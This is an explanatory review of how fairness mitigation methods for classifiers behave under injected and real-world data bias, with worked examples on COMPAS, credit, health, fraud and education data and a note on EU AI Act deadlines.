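In *On Testing and Comparing Fair classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) tested nine fair classifiers, eight of them from AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit. They used four real datasets (Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing) and an artificial one with 100 features and 20,000 training examples. They tested each classifier on the grid described earlier, with 100 combinations of β_pos and β_neg and ten levels of ν.

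A method is considered stable here if its error rate and unfairness change little as the injected bias changes. Most of the methods were unstable, and they often became both less accurate and less fair than a plain logistic regression trained on the original data. Reweighing, adaptive reweighting and exponentiated gradient stayed stable for missing positives, missing negatives and flipped labels. Equalised odds post-processing kept the equal opportunity gap steady, except on German Credit, but its error rate varied. Prejudice remover did well on the artificial data but poorly on the real datasets.

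Sharma's thesis gives averages for COMPAS over the 100 combinations of β_pos and β_neg. The table shows the versions built on logistic regression. The last column is the standard deviation of the equal opportunity gap across the combinations.

| Method | Error rate | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Spread of that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 32.4% | 0.206 | 0.126 | 0.024 |
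| Reweighing | 32.7% | 0.198 | 0.123 | 0.037 |
| Adaptive reweighting | 39.0% | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 33.3% | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| Grid search | 33.6% | 0.194 | 0.163 | 0.096 |
| Subgroup fairness (Kearns) | 41.0% | 0.113 | 0.097 | 0.082 |
| Prejudice remover | 65.4% | 0.303 | 0.246 | 0.118 |
| Equalised odds post-processing | 37.0% | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.021 |
| Calibrated equalised odds | 34.3% | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.092 |
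| Reject option | 41.5% | 0.079 | 0.038 | 0.019 |

Exponentiated gradient looks best here. It removed about three quarters of the equal opportunity gap and added less than one point of error. Adaptive reweighting reduced the gap further but made the model misclassify an extra 7% of defendants. Reweighing was stable and accurate, but it left the model about as unfair as plain logistic regression, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method.

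Grid search is supposed to approximate the same solution as exponentiated gradient, but its gap was more than five times as large. Sharma suggests that randomised classifiers may work better with biased data, and cites other work that suggests the same.

Prejudice remover's 65% error rate looks like a mistake. Reversing all its predictions would lower the rate to 35%, which is close to the other methods. The error rate also varied little across the settings, so labels coded the wrong way round are a more likely cause than data bias.

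Plain logistic regression had the lowest error rate in the table and a smaller equal opportunity gap than three of the nine methods (grid search, prejudice remover and calibrated equalised odds). Sharma and colleagues report the same pattern across datasets, with an ordinary model "trained on the right data" often beating most fair classifiers trained on biased data in both accuracy and fairness. Because the ordinary model in that comparison has better data, the result is a good argument for spending money on data collection, but it does not help a lender who has only the biased records.

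The row for plain logistic regression may also describe models trained on the original data. Its error rate has a standard deviation of only 1.1 points across the grid. A model that can identify group B should have a cut-off for that group anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91, depending on the injection, so its error rate should vary much more.

Averaging over the grid also mixes opposite biases. In 45 of the 100 combinations, more of group B's positives are missing than its negatives. In another 45, more of its negatives are missing, and in the remaining ten the deletion is random. A method that always favours group B could correct the first kind of bias and worsen the second, and neither effect would be visible in the average.

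### What the theorems about reweighing guarantee

Sharma and colleagues proved that a developer who knows β_pos can recover the best fair classifier from biased data by changing the cost of errors in group B. Let λ measure how much the developer is willing to pay for demographic parity, with 0 meaning nothing. On the original data, the best cut-offs are (1 + λ)/2 for group A and (1 − λ)/2 for group B. When only some of group B's positives remain, the developer should set

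cost of a false positive in B = cost of a false negative in B × β_pos(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

With β_pos = 1/3 and λ = 0.1, a false positive is weighted 27% as heavily as a false negative. The classifier then accepts members of group B whose recorded chance is at least 21%, which corresponds to a true chance of 45%, as it should. But someone with only the biased records rarely knows β_pos.

Ordinary reweighing doesn't require β_pos, and a second theorem addresses its stability. Write L for a classifier's loss on the original data, L′ for its reweighed loss on the biased data, and m for the size of the smallest combination of group and label in the original data divided by the size of the largest. After deletion of either group B's positives or its negatives,

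(m²/4) L ≤ L′ ≤ (4/m) L

β does not appear in either limit, so the reweighed loss stays within a fixed range of the true loss however many people are missing. The worked example shows why. If 99% of group B's 1,000 positives disappear, the ten that remain are 0.1% of the training records. Reweighing gives each of them a weight of about 50, so together they make up 5.6% of the total weight, against 10% in the original data. Ordinary training could ignore the ten, but reweighed training can't.

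The theorem is too loose to predict accuracy. Sharma and colleagues use it to derive an upper limit on the trained classifier's loss of 16/m³ times the lowest achievable loss, plus a sampling error. In the worked example, m is 1,000/4,500, so the multiplier is 1,458. The limit on the error rate is therefore below 100% only if the best possible classifier misclassifies fewer than 7 people in 10,000. The sampling error also matters, because ten people representing 500 may not resemble the other 490, and the amount of data needed to control this error grows with 1/β².

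### Eight methods and three biases

Legast and colleagues compared eight mitigation methods that work before or after training, using data from the two online courses and the balanced version of the Portuguese pupil data. They injected label bias by penalizing scores, and selection bias through self-selection and malicious selection. They counted a method as successful if it brought a model trained on biased data back to the level of an unmitigated model trained on the original data.

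The table summarises their conclusions for random forests, excluding the most extreme bias levels. "Restores" means results came close to those of the model trained on the original data. "Harms" means the method introduced significant unfairness, and "no help" means the effects were mostly neutral or negative.

| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | helps | restores | restores |
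| Massaging | helps | harms | harms |
| Removing the group attribute | helps | restores | restores |
| Equalised odds post-processing | no help | no help | no help |
| Calibrated equalised odds | no help | harms | harms |
| Reject option, demographic parity | restores | harms | harms |
| Reject option, equal opportunity | varies | varies | harms |
| Reject option, average odds | varies | varies | no help |

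Reweighing did well under both kinds of selection bias. It improved accuracy or kept it close to that of the unmitigated model, and it usually kept the parity gap near or below that of the model trained on the original data. The cut-off formula explains why. Deleting people according to group and label multiplies each group's odds of a positive label by a constant, and reweighing cancels the difference between the constants. If the true base rates are equal, both groups end up with the same cut-off. In the worked example, with half of group B's positives missing and no labels flipped, that cut-off is 0.53, which is slightly too strict for everyone because the missing people have lowered the overall base rate.

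Reweighing handled label bias less well, especially at high levels, where accuracy fell. In the technical course, men are group B and make up 82% of the students, so their passes mislabelled as fails lower the overall pass rate that reweighing imposes on both groups. Suppose half of the men's passes were flipped to fails at random. Ordinary training would then set the cut-off on the true probability of passing at 0.5 for women and 1 for men. With a true pass rate of 48% in both groups, reweighing would lower the men's cut-off only to 0.89 and raise the women's to 0.70.

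Reject option classification aimed at demographic parity was the best method for moderate and high label bias. Flipped labels do not distort the parity gap, so the method relied on a correct measurement. At low bias levels in the balanced pupil data, however, it made the model less accurate than no mitigation. Massaging applies the same idea at an earlier stage and showed the same pattern, with smaller gains in accuracy.

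Massaging and reject option classification harmed models in different ways under selection bias. Massaging turns correct training labels into wrong ones, so it injects label bias into data that had none. Reject option classification leaves the training labels alone and changes only uncertain predictions, some of which were wrong anyway. That made it less harmful than massaging under self-selection, but it over-corrected more than massaging did under malicious selection.

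Methods based on equalised odds performed poorly because they depend on error rates measured against biased labels. Equalised odds post-processing sometimes narrowed the gaps, but usually lowered accuracy when it did. It also produced no model when the classifier gave everyone in one group the same prediction. Legast and colleagues used a version that takes only yes-or-no predictions, and they expect one based on scores to fail less often.

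### When relabelling runs in the wrong direction

As Legast and colleagues ran them, massaging and reject option classification only ever favour group B. This helps when label bias has made a classifier too strict with group B, but not when self-selection has already made it too lenient.

The next table gives the minimum true chance of a positive label that members of each group need to be classified as positive, with and without a reject option band from 0.45 to 0.55. Label bias is ν = 0.2, and self-selection is the earlier case in which 100 positives and 400 negatives left group B.

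| Injected bias | Method | Group A's cut-off | Group B's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | none | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Label bias | reject option | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Self-selection | none | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Self-selection | reject option | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The same band nearly equalises the two standards under label bias and triples the difference between them under self-selection.

Massaging can go wrong in the same way. After self-selection in the worked example, the recorded base rate is 45% in group B and 40% in group A. Closing the gap takes 79 label changes in each group. A program that calculates this number from the size of the gap, but always makes the changes in group B's favour, would raise group B to 49% and lower group A to 39%, doubling the gap. Making the changes in the other direction would close the gap. Either way, the changes would add 158 errors, because all the labels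 were correct to begin with.

A mitigation method can also overcorrect. Malicious selection at p_u = 0.5 gives group A a cut-off of 0.33 and group B a cut-off of 0.67. A reject option band from 1/3 to 2/3 would restore both cut-offs to exactly one half. Tuning for equal opportunity should stop at this band, because random deletion within each label leaves true positive rates unchanged. Tuning for demographic parity widens the band further, because a gap remains on the biased validation data. In the technical course, the equal opportunity version improved every measure under malicious selection, while the parity version turned the unfairness against group A.

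### Why the studies disagree

Both comparisons support reweighing for under-representation and show that equalised odds post-processing reduces accuracy. They differ most on reweighing under label bias, where Sharma and colleagues found it stable and Legast and colleagues found it only moderately useful.

The way each team changed labels probably explains much of this. Sharma and colleagues flipped positive labels at random, so the positives that remained in group B were a representative sample of its good candidates, and giving them more weight could make up for the ones that were flipped. A score penalty leaves almost no positive records for members of group B just above the pass mark, so reweighting has almost no examples there to give more weight to. Relabelling suits this bias much better because the highest-ranked negatives in group B are the students who failed only because of the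 penalty.

The studies also define success differently. Sharma and colleagues look for low error, small gaps and little variation. Legast and colleagues measure how close the resulting model is to one trained on clean data. A method that changes almost nothing can look stable by the first definition, as reweighing did on COMPAS, but it would score well by the second only if the injected bias had done little damage.

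Base rates also affect the comparison. Legast and colleagues used data in which the groups pass at almost the same rate, so equalising base rates moves the records closer to the truth. In Adult, the original base rates for men and women are far apart, so reweighing the data even without injected bias would give men a cut-off of about 0.59 and women about 0.28 in a model that can tell men and women apart. These different cut-offs may be desirable as policy, but they lower accuracy on the original labels.

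Baumann and colleagues found something similar with artificial data. When past disadvantage had actually lowered group B's test scores, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy more as the disadvantage grew. They also concluded that post-processing works against several types of bias unless the labels are mismeasured. Most of the criteria they enforced rely on the recorded labels, and the label-based methods that Legast and colleagues tried also did badly. Demographic parity is an exception because it does not use labels, so the success of reject option classification under label bias may not contradict Baumann and colleagues' conclusion.

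Legast and colleagues found that removing the group attribute was among the best methods, failing only when label bias affected most of the dataset. This result calls for more caution, because sex and passing were almost unrelated in their original data, and they expect the method to do worse where proxies are stronger. In Baumann and colleagues' college admissions example, removing the attribute could add unfairness when the test understated group B's skills. If the test takes 50 points off everyone in group B, a model given the group attribute can learn that a score of 1,150 in group B means the same as 1,200 in group A. Without the attribute, the model has to treat the lower score as lower ability. When the scores were accurate and past disadvantage had lowered group B's skills, removing the attribute changed nothing, because the scores already reflected the difference in skills.

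Legast and colleagues' 2026 comparison omits exponentiated gradient, the strongest performer on COMPAS. They left out methods that work during training because optimising accuracy and fairness together can lead a model to accept the weakest members of a disadvantaged group ahead of stronger ones. Baumann and colleagues explain that this can happen when the rule must equalise, across groups, the share of accepted people who are truly positive. But under demographic parity or equal opportunity, the most accurate rule still accepts the strongest candidates in each group first. Exponentiated gradient is therefore worth testing on data with near-equal base rates.

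### Matching the method to the bias

The following table combines these results for cases where the true base rates are close and the developer has some idea of what went wrong with the records.

| Problem in the records | Better choices | Poor choices |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates from group B are missing | reweighing, exponentiated gradient with equal opportunity or equalised odds | massaging or reject option aimed at demographic parity |
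| Weak candidates from group B are missing | reweighing, removing the group attribute | massaging, any form of reject option |
| Good candidates from group B have negative labels | reject option aimed at demographic parity, massaging | equalised odds post-processing |
| A feature understates group B's ability | a model that uses the group attribute | removing the group attribute |

Some of these entries rest on more evidence than others. The advice on weak candidates comes mainly from one team and three student datasets, two of which came from the same online university. Because their datasets differ in several ways at once, Legast and colleagues caution that they can't tell which characteristic makes a method succeed on one dataset and fail on another. Neither team tested deletion and flipping together, although Blum and Stangl showed that reweighing can fail when both are present.

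Results from Souligne and colleagues show how much it matters whether a mitigation method suits the bias in the data. They built artificial medical datasets with biases that particular methods in their twelve-method FairSelect toolkit are meant to correct. On those datasets, methods used alone reduced the equalised odds gap by an average of 1.8 points and accuracy by 0.4 points. They then predicted strokes among 11,160 real patients with an irregular heartbeat, where nobody had designed the bias to suit the method. Only 22% of the single-method runs reduced the gap, and on average it grew by 7.2 points.

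On the artificial data, combining methods reduced the gap by an average of 3.3 points, nearly twice as much as single methods. On the stroke data, combinations did worse on average than single methods. They increased the gap by 16.3 points, and only 26% of them reduced it. Some combinations still worked well. Reweighing followed by an ensemble trained on balanced samples of each group cut a random forest's gap from 6.3 points to 1.4, with almost no change in accuracy.

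The stroke data was a hard test for reasons unrelated to mitigation. The training and test patients came from different states and years, and 7% of the training patients had a stroke, compared with 15% of the test patients. Comparing combinations of race and sex also left fewer patients in each group, which made the gaps noisier. Even so, a developer who picked one of these methods without knowing the bias would have widened the gap more often than narrowed it.

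When the type of bias is unknown, the choice of method should depend partly on how much harm a wrong guess would do. The main harm from reweighing data with mild label bias is that some of the unfairness remains. Massaging data with missing people corrupts correct labels, and after self-selection it favours the group that the model already favours. Reweighing is therefore the safer first attempt if the true base rates are similar. With trustworthy labels for a few hundred members of group B, the developer could check whether the cut-off for that group was too high or too low before choosing a method that can move it in only one direction.

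## What injected bias can and cannot show about real-world bias

Injecting bias into data can refute a general claim that a mitigation method works, since one clear failure is enough, but success in an easy case is much weaker evidence for such a claim. For example, demographic parity fails to recover h\* when half of group B's positives are missing, even with perfectly predictable labels and unlimited data. That failure is a good reason not to rely on it to repair missing data in harder conditions.

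Injection also lets researchers study one type of bias at a time. Legast and colleagues used it this way to find that massaging helps with label bias but does harm when people are missing from the data. Researchers can use injection to check whether a theorem's prediction holds in samples of realistic size. In the sandbox experiments, constrained training produced a classifier that agreed with h\* on 98% of people, but only with 30,000 training examples. Akpinar and colleagues, who built the sandbox, describe their injected biases as highly simplified. They treat such results as hypotheses for further work and warn against reading them as proof that a method works in practice.

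How well the results apply to real bias depends on how closely it resembles the injected bias. In Blum and Stangl's model, bias does not depend on people's features, affects only labels and sampling, and happens once. An injection study also requires known true labels and group memberships. Researchers have found real cases that violate each of these assumptions.

### Bias that depends on the features

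Equal opportunity recovers h\* because random flipping doesn't change the true positive rate of h\*. Suppose group B has 200 members, 100 of them truly positive, and h\* classifies 80 of those 100 as positive. The table compares two ways of flipping 20 positive labels.

| Group B | Truly positive | Truly negative | Recorded positive after random flips | Recorded positive after flipping weak files |
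|---|---|---|---|---|
| h\* accepts | 80 | 20 | 64 | 80 |
| h\* rejects | 20 | 80 | 16 | 0 |
| Measured true positive rate of h\* | 80% | | 80% | 100% |

In the last column, raters mark down the good candidates with weak files, who are the same people h\* misses, so the measured true positive rate of h\* in group B rises to 100%. If the rate in group A is 80%, h\* violates equal opportunity on these records, so constrained training cannot return it.

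The constraint then hurts group B. Suppose group A has 600 members with the same pattern and correct labels. Raising its true positive rate to 100% would mean accepting all 300 people h\* rejects, which adds 180 errors. Lowering group B's measured rate to 80% means rejecting 20 of the people h\* accepts, which adds only 12 recorded errors, so the learner lowers group B's rate. Sixteen of those 20 are good candidates, so group B's real true positive rate falls from 80% to 64%. Ordinary training would have returned h\* and kept the real rate at 80%.

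No value of ν can expose this failure, because ν is the same for every positive member of group B. Real errors do vary with features. For example, the volunteers who guessed Portuguese pupils' results marked down students who studied little. In US criminal justice, the size of the bias seems to depend on the offence. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, report limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. By contrast, surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. A single flip rate would be wrong for at least one of these types of crime.

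Label errors in both directions can also prevent the constraint from recovering h\*. In one sandbox experiment, Akpinar and colleagues reversed 40% of labels in group A and a different share in group B. This gives h\* different true positive rates in the two groups, so the constraint excludes it. As the difference between the two shares grew, the trained classifier agreed with h\* less often in group B.

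### Bias in the features

The model also treats everyone's features as correct. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, study files that are more complete for some people than for others. US government agencies routinely hold medical claims for people on public insurance such as Medicaid, but not for the privately insured. If a privately insured mother has been treated for a mental illness, her file may show zero treatments, as it would if she had had none.

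Nobody is missing from such data and every outcome can be correct, so β_pos, β_neg and ν all stay at their no-bias values. The poorer group also has the more complete files, whereas Blum and Stangl assume the advantaged group has the clean data.

The study used records of newborn children from a US county to predict which families would have a child removed by protective services within three years. The researchers trained one model on the original data and another after setting the behavioural health features to zero for every family not on Medicaid. If the county selected up to a tenth of families, it would select those on Medicaid about 10% more often with the second model than with the first. The researchers think the real effect could be larger, since the original data probably already lacked some private treatment. But this experiment also injected bias, so the 10% measures the effect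 of removing more data, not how much was missing to begin with.

Standard repairs for missing data did not work reliably. When the researchers dropped the behavioural health features, the disparity between families with and without Medicaid reversed, and the model selected more Black families when the overall selection rate was below about 7%. In a separate COMPAS experiment, they hid some defendants' prior offences and then replaced every zero with an estimate, which over-corrected because many of the zeros were accurate. Training only on defendants with at least one recorded offence recovered the right formula but made the disparity worse, since a correct formula still underestimates risk when someone's file is incomplete.

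Their own method requires m, the share of true values that reach the file. If entries go missing at random, the best single number to put in place of a zero is

average recorded value × (1 − m) / (m × share of people with a recorded zero)

Suppose 20 of 100 privately insured parents had three treatments each, and m is one quarter. The file then shows three treatments for five parents and none for 95. The average recorded value is 0.15, and the formula gives 0.15 × 0.75 / (0.25 × 0.95), or about 0.47 treatments. On COMPAS, combining this step with a corrected training objective reduced the disparity considerably without visibly reducing accuracy. However, this was a favourable test because the researchers had generated the outcomes from a linear formula.

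### When the recorded outcome stands for something else

The health-care algorithm that Petersen and colleagues mentioned predicted spending as a stand-in for need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues measured the consequences in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing that disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could measure the disparity because the records also contained direct information about illness.

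Akpinar and colleagues point out that enforcing equalised odds on spending would not solve the problem. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 sick patients. Past spending is high for 80 of them in group A and 40 in group B, which has had less access to care, and no healthy patient has high spending. A classifier that selects three quarters of the high spenders in each group and nobody else satisfies equalised odds on spending, but it selects 60 of the sick patients in group A and only 30 in group B.

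| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 100 |
| … with high spending | 80 | 40 |
| … selected | 60 | 30 |
| True positive rate, measured by spending | 75% | 75% |
| True positive rate, measured by illness | 60% | 30% |

Simulating this with random flips would miss the problem. The classifier would then also select 75% of the sick patients with low spending, and both groups would have a true positive rate of 75% by either measure. In reality, the files record how much care people have used, so a model can learn who tends to spend little. Group A's labels also miss a fifth of its sick patients.

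It is harder to establish who actually offended from arrest data, because undetected offences are not recorded. Researchers who inject bias into COMPAS therefore start from arrest labels that may already favour one group.

Recorded group membership can also be wrong. If a classifier finds 80% of the positives in group A and 60% in group B, and a fifth of the positives recorded under group B really belong to group A, its measured rate for group B is 64%, and the gap appears to be 16 points instead of 20.

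### Decisions that shape the next training set

A model's decisions can determine which labels the next model learns from. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studied this with over 500,000 online applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. If a bank blocks an application, it never learns whether it was fraudulent, but banks commonly record blocked applications as fraud and train the next model on them.

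Recording blocked applications as fraud can quickly corrupt a bank's labels. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and the bank's model wrongly blocks 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 495. The bank later finds out about any fraud the model missed, so its records eventually show 595 cases of fraud, of which 495, or 83%, are honest applications.

Pombal and colleagues replayed the process over four rounds, each a month apart, treating the labels in the bank's data as the truth. In every round they set the model to block 5% of honest applicants, as measured on the corrupted validation data. The share of honest older applicants actually blocked rose from about 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. For younger applicants it reached 15%. The paper also gives 15% as the younger group's starting rate, but this is probably a misprint, since the paper describes a threefold increase.

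Separate cut-offs for the two age groups equalised the measured rates, but the real rates still tended to drift apart. When the researchers discarded older training data, the measured rates came closer to the real ones, but the gap between age groups widened. Repeating Blum and Stangl's two steps with fixed parameters would not reproduce this, because each model's output determines whose labels are wrong in the next round.

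People also change their behaviour in response to a model. In another experiment, the researchers added two features that made fraud easier to detect in one group during training. At test time they made both features useless, as if fraudsters had adapted. The models that had looked best became less accurate and less fair, and did worse than models trained without the two features. An injection study that splits one dataset at random cannot detect this problem, because its test set comes from the same period as its training set.

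### Why the data does not reveal the bias parameters

A developer cannot calculate all of β_pos, β_neg and ν from biased records alone. Random under-representation does not show up in the records. If group B has 2,000 records, they could cover all of its members or a tenth of them, and only an outside count can show which. The base rate does not identify the other biases either, since deleting records, flipping labels or doing both could lower it from 40% to 20%.

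The features do not resolve the ambiguity either. Sharma and Deshpande show that deletion changes the recorded chances by the same formula as a real difference in base rates, provided positives and negatives each keep the same mix of features. The table gives two explanations for the same records.

| | Half the good candidates are missing | Group B's base rate is really lower |
|---|---|---|
| True positives and negatives | 1,000 and 1,500 | 500 and 1,500 |
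| Recorded positives and negatives | 500 and 1,500 | 500 and 1,500 |
| True chance for someone with a recorded chance of 40% | 57% | 40% |
| Most accurate decision | accept | reject |

The two files can match record for record, so collecting more data of the same kind will not help tell them apart. Correcting for missing people makes the classifier more accurate in the left-hand column and less accurate in the right-hand one.

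The parameters are easier to find if we assume that the groups are truly alike. In Blum and Stangl's model, group A's clean labels reveal δ. Suppose δ is 0.1, and group B's recorded chances of a positive label are 65% for the people h\* accepts and 4% for the rest. Under that assumption, only c = β_neg/β_pos = 2 and ν = 0.2 fit those figures. But the figures also fit a group with correct records whose true chances are 65% and 4%, so we can infer bias from them only by assuming in advance that the groups don't really differ.

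Some researchers estimate the error rates anyway. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) did this on Adult and a dataset of arrests, without injecting any errors. On the arrest data, its two correction methods lowered the equalised odds violation from 4.5 to 2.9 and 1.9, with some loss of accuracy. On Adult, they raised it from 0.5 to 3.5 and 3.8. The paper suggests that the arrest labels may contain more human bias. That is plausible, but both sets of scores rely on the recorded labels, so the improvement is not evidence that any particular label was wrong.

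### Can a developer detect the bias?

Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, a summary of three measures that a developer can calculate without an unbiased test set. One is proxy strength, or how well the other features predict group membership. It doesn't require an unbiased test set because it uses no outcome labels. But strong proxies are only a risk factor, and can exist in data with no errors.

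Representation difference (RD) is group A's share of the records minus group B's. In the worked example, group A had 7,500 people and group B had 2,500, so RD was 0.50. Deleting 500 members of group B raises it to 0.58, whether the deletion is random or removes only good candidates. Only the deletion of good candidates moves the cut-off, so RD does not capture the difference that matters most for classification. A developer also needs to know each group's share of the target population before calling any value too high.

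Separation difference (SD) is meant to detect label bias. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on part of the data, scores the rest, and checks how well the scores separate recorded positives from recorded negatives. Write M(s, t) for the chance that a positive from group s gets a higher score than a negative from group t. Then

SD = ½[M(A, B) − M(B, A) + M(A, A) − M(B, B)]

Rearranging the terms makes it easier to interpret:

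SD = ½[(M(A, A) − M(B, A)) + (M(A, B) − M(B, B))]

Each pair of round brackets compares group A's positives with group B's positives against the same negatives. SD is therefore high when group B's recorded positives tend to get lower scores than group A's. Label bias can cause this by training the model to score members of group B lower, but only if the features reveal group membership. If label flips are random and the model scores both groups' positives alike, SD is zero no matter how many labels are wrong.

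Ceccon and colleagues tested the measures by injecting bias. Each measure responded mainly to the bias it was designed for, except that SD barely rose on COMPAS as the researchers flipped more labels. Weak proxies may partly explain this, although SD rose on Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak.

All the injected flips were random, but SD can indicate bias against the wrong group when label flips are not random. In the example where raters marked down the 20 good candidates with weak files, all of group B's remaining positives have strong files, compared with 80% of group A's. If the model gives all strong files one score and all weak files a lower one, and a tie counts as half, SD is −0.10. A developer would conclude that any label bias was against group A.

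A high SD can also come from correct labels. Ceccon and colleagues interpret the profile for Adult, where group B is unmarried people, as a sign of considerable label bias. But a model that predicts income partly from household details may give unmarried high earners low scores even if the survey recorded everyone's income correctly. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. They give no thresholds for mild or excessive bias.

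The profile is more useful for predicting how a model will behave. It suggested that removing proxies would help on Adult and make little difference on Folktables, and Ceccon and colleagues found this when they removed the strongest proxy from each dataset.

Methods that correct labels have a similar gap in their evidence. Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, found that their method's corrections were right 86.7% of the time on artificial data, compared with 71.9% for a baseline. On Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, they report that the shares of favourable labels in the two groups became more equal, but this would also happen if the method changed correct labels. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) had the same problem with real data. It had no clean labels for testing, so it used a correction method on the test set too, and it advises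 readers to interpret the results carefully because nobody can determine the unbiased labels.

### Reporting a range instead of one estimate

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies the assumed amount of bias to see how a conclusion changes and how much bias would overturn it. Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to the COMPAS risk scores. They let α be the share of all white defendants who reoffended without being caught and, for simplicity, assumed that the records for Black defendants were correct.

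At α = 0.12, the true reoffending rates in the two groups are equal. The table shows what this could mean for every 100 white defendants. The counts come from the published error rates and the base rate given earlier, with some rounding.

| Where the 12 hidden reoffenders are | Reoffenders rated low risk | Non-reoffenders rated high risk |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 19 of 39 (49%) | 14 of 61 (23%) |
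| All rated low risk | 31 of 51 (61%) | 14 of 49 (29%) |
| Spread like the known reoffenders | 25 of 51 (49%) | 8 of 49 (16%) |
| All rated high risk | 19 of 51 (37%) | 2 of 49 (4%) |

If the errors are random in the way Blum and Stangl assume, the share of white reoffenders rated low risk has a single value, shown in the third row. Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 37% to 61%. Fogliato and colleagues accept that the extremes are unlikely, but the data generally cannot rule them out.

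The analysis still supports the conclusion that the disparities ProPublica found in COMPAS would not disappear if the groups' true reoffending rates were equal. ProPublica had found that the tool rated more Black non-reoffenders high risk and more white reoffenders low risk, which some people attributed to the groups' different rearrest rates. In the example, the gap among non-reoffenders narrows only if the tool rated at most two of the 12 hidden reoffenders high risk, and the gap among reoffenders narrows only if it rated at least seven of them high risk. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one of the disparities must be larger than it appeared. For most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low risk, the researchers found larger disparities than the recorded ones.

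Injection studies can report results in a similar way. In the earlier lending example with unequal base rates, demographic parity raised accuracy only when ν was above 20%. A lender can use that result without knowing ν exactly if there is good evidence that ν is well above or below 20%.

### Checking against human errors and outside evidence

The Portuguese school data includes both real exam results and volunteers' guesses, so it can be used to partly check conclusions from injected bias. *ProbLog4Fairness* compared its method with other mitigation methods on these pupils. Its method predicted the exam results better than the others did, with a gap between boys and girls close to the true one, but the other methods wrongly appeared better when scored against the volunteers' guesses. Together with the earlier result from *ABCFair*, this supports the warning from injection experiments about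 biased test sets, though both studies used the same small dataset.

They provide less support for any particular ranking of methods. A more direct test would start from the exam results and randomly flip the labels of 30% of the passing boys and 15% of the passing girls, the rates at which the volunteers' rankings wrongly marked them as failing. If the mitigation methods then ranked the same way as they do with the volunteers' labels, random flipping would be a reasonable substitute for this kind of human error.

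Other evidence could help researchers choose realistic amounts of bias, instead of trying everything from 0% to 90%.

| Unknown quantity | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| β_pos and β_neg | a survey of everyone who could have applied, including how qualified they are | people who stay away from the employer may also avoid the survey |
| ν | fresh labels for a random sample of group B's recorded negatives | the new raters may share the old bias |
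| raters' bias by type of candidate | an audit that sends out matched CVs with different names | covers only the jobs and CVs tested |
| share of feature values missing | linked records, such as private insurance claims | the linked records may be incomplete too |
| outcomes of people a model rejects | approving a small random sample of them | costly, and sometimes unsafe |

Relabeling a fairly small sample can give a usable estimate of ν. In the worked example, group B's training data has 400 recorded positives and 1,600 recorded negatives. Suppose reviewers who cannot see the old labels or anyone's group check 160 of the negatives and find that ten are truly positive. That suggests about 100 errors among the 1,600, so ν is about 100/500, or 20%. With a sample this small, ν could plausibly be between 9% and 29%. The reviewers should also record which candidates had the wrong labels, because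 random flips and flips of weak files can produce the same ν.

In their under-reporting study, Akpinar and colleagues suggest using linked private insurance claims to estimate how many recorded zeros are correct. Without such data, they estimate the reporting rate from the files themselves, which requires values to be missing at random within each group.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take steps to detect and mitigate them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs and some credit scoring as high-risk. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law leaves "completely undefined" how to meet this requirement in practice, and offer their Data Bias Profile as a possible starting point for documentation.

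These duties do not yet apply. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone parts of the Act, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit tools, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The data governance duties themselves are unchanged.

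An injection test could help a provider justify its choice of mitigation method by showing how the method responds to the biases the provider suspects. It would not satisfy a duty to examine the provider's own data, because the provider added the bias itself. A low SD or small gaps on held-out company records would also be weak evidence, for the reasons above. The postponement leaves enough time to collect new labels for a few hundred people or to link the company's files to an outside source. Either would reveal more about the data than another fairness score calculated from the original labels.
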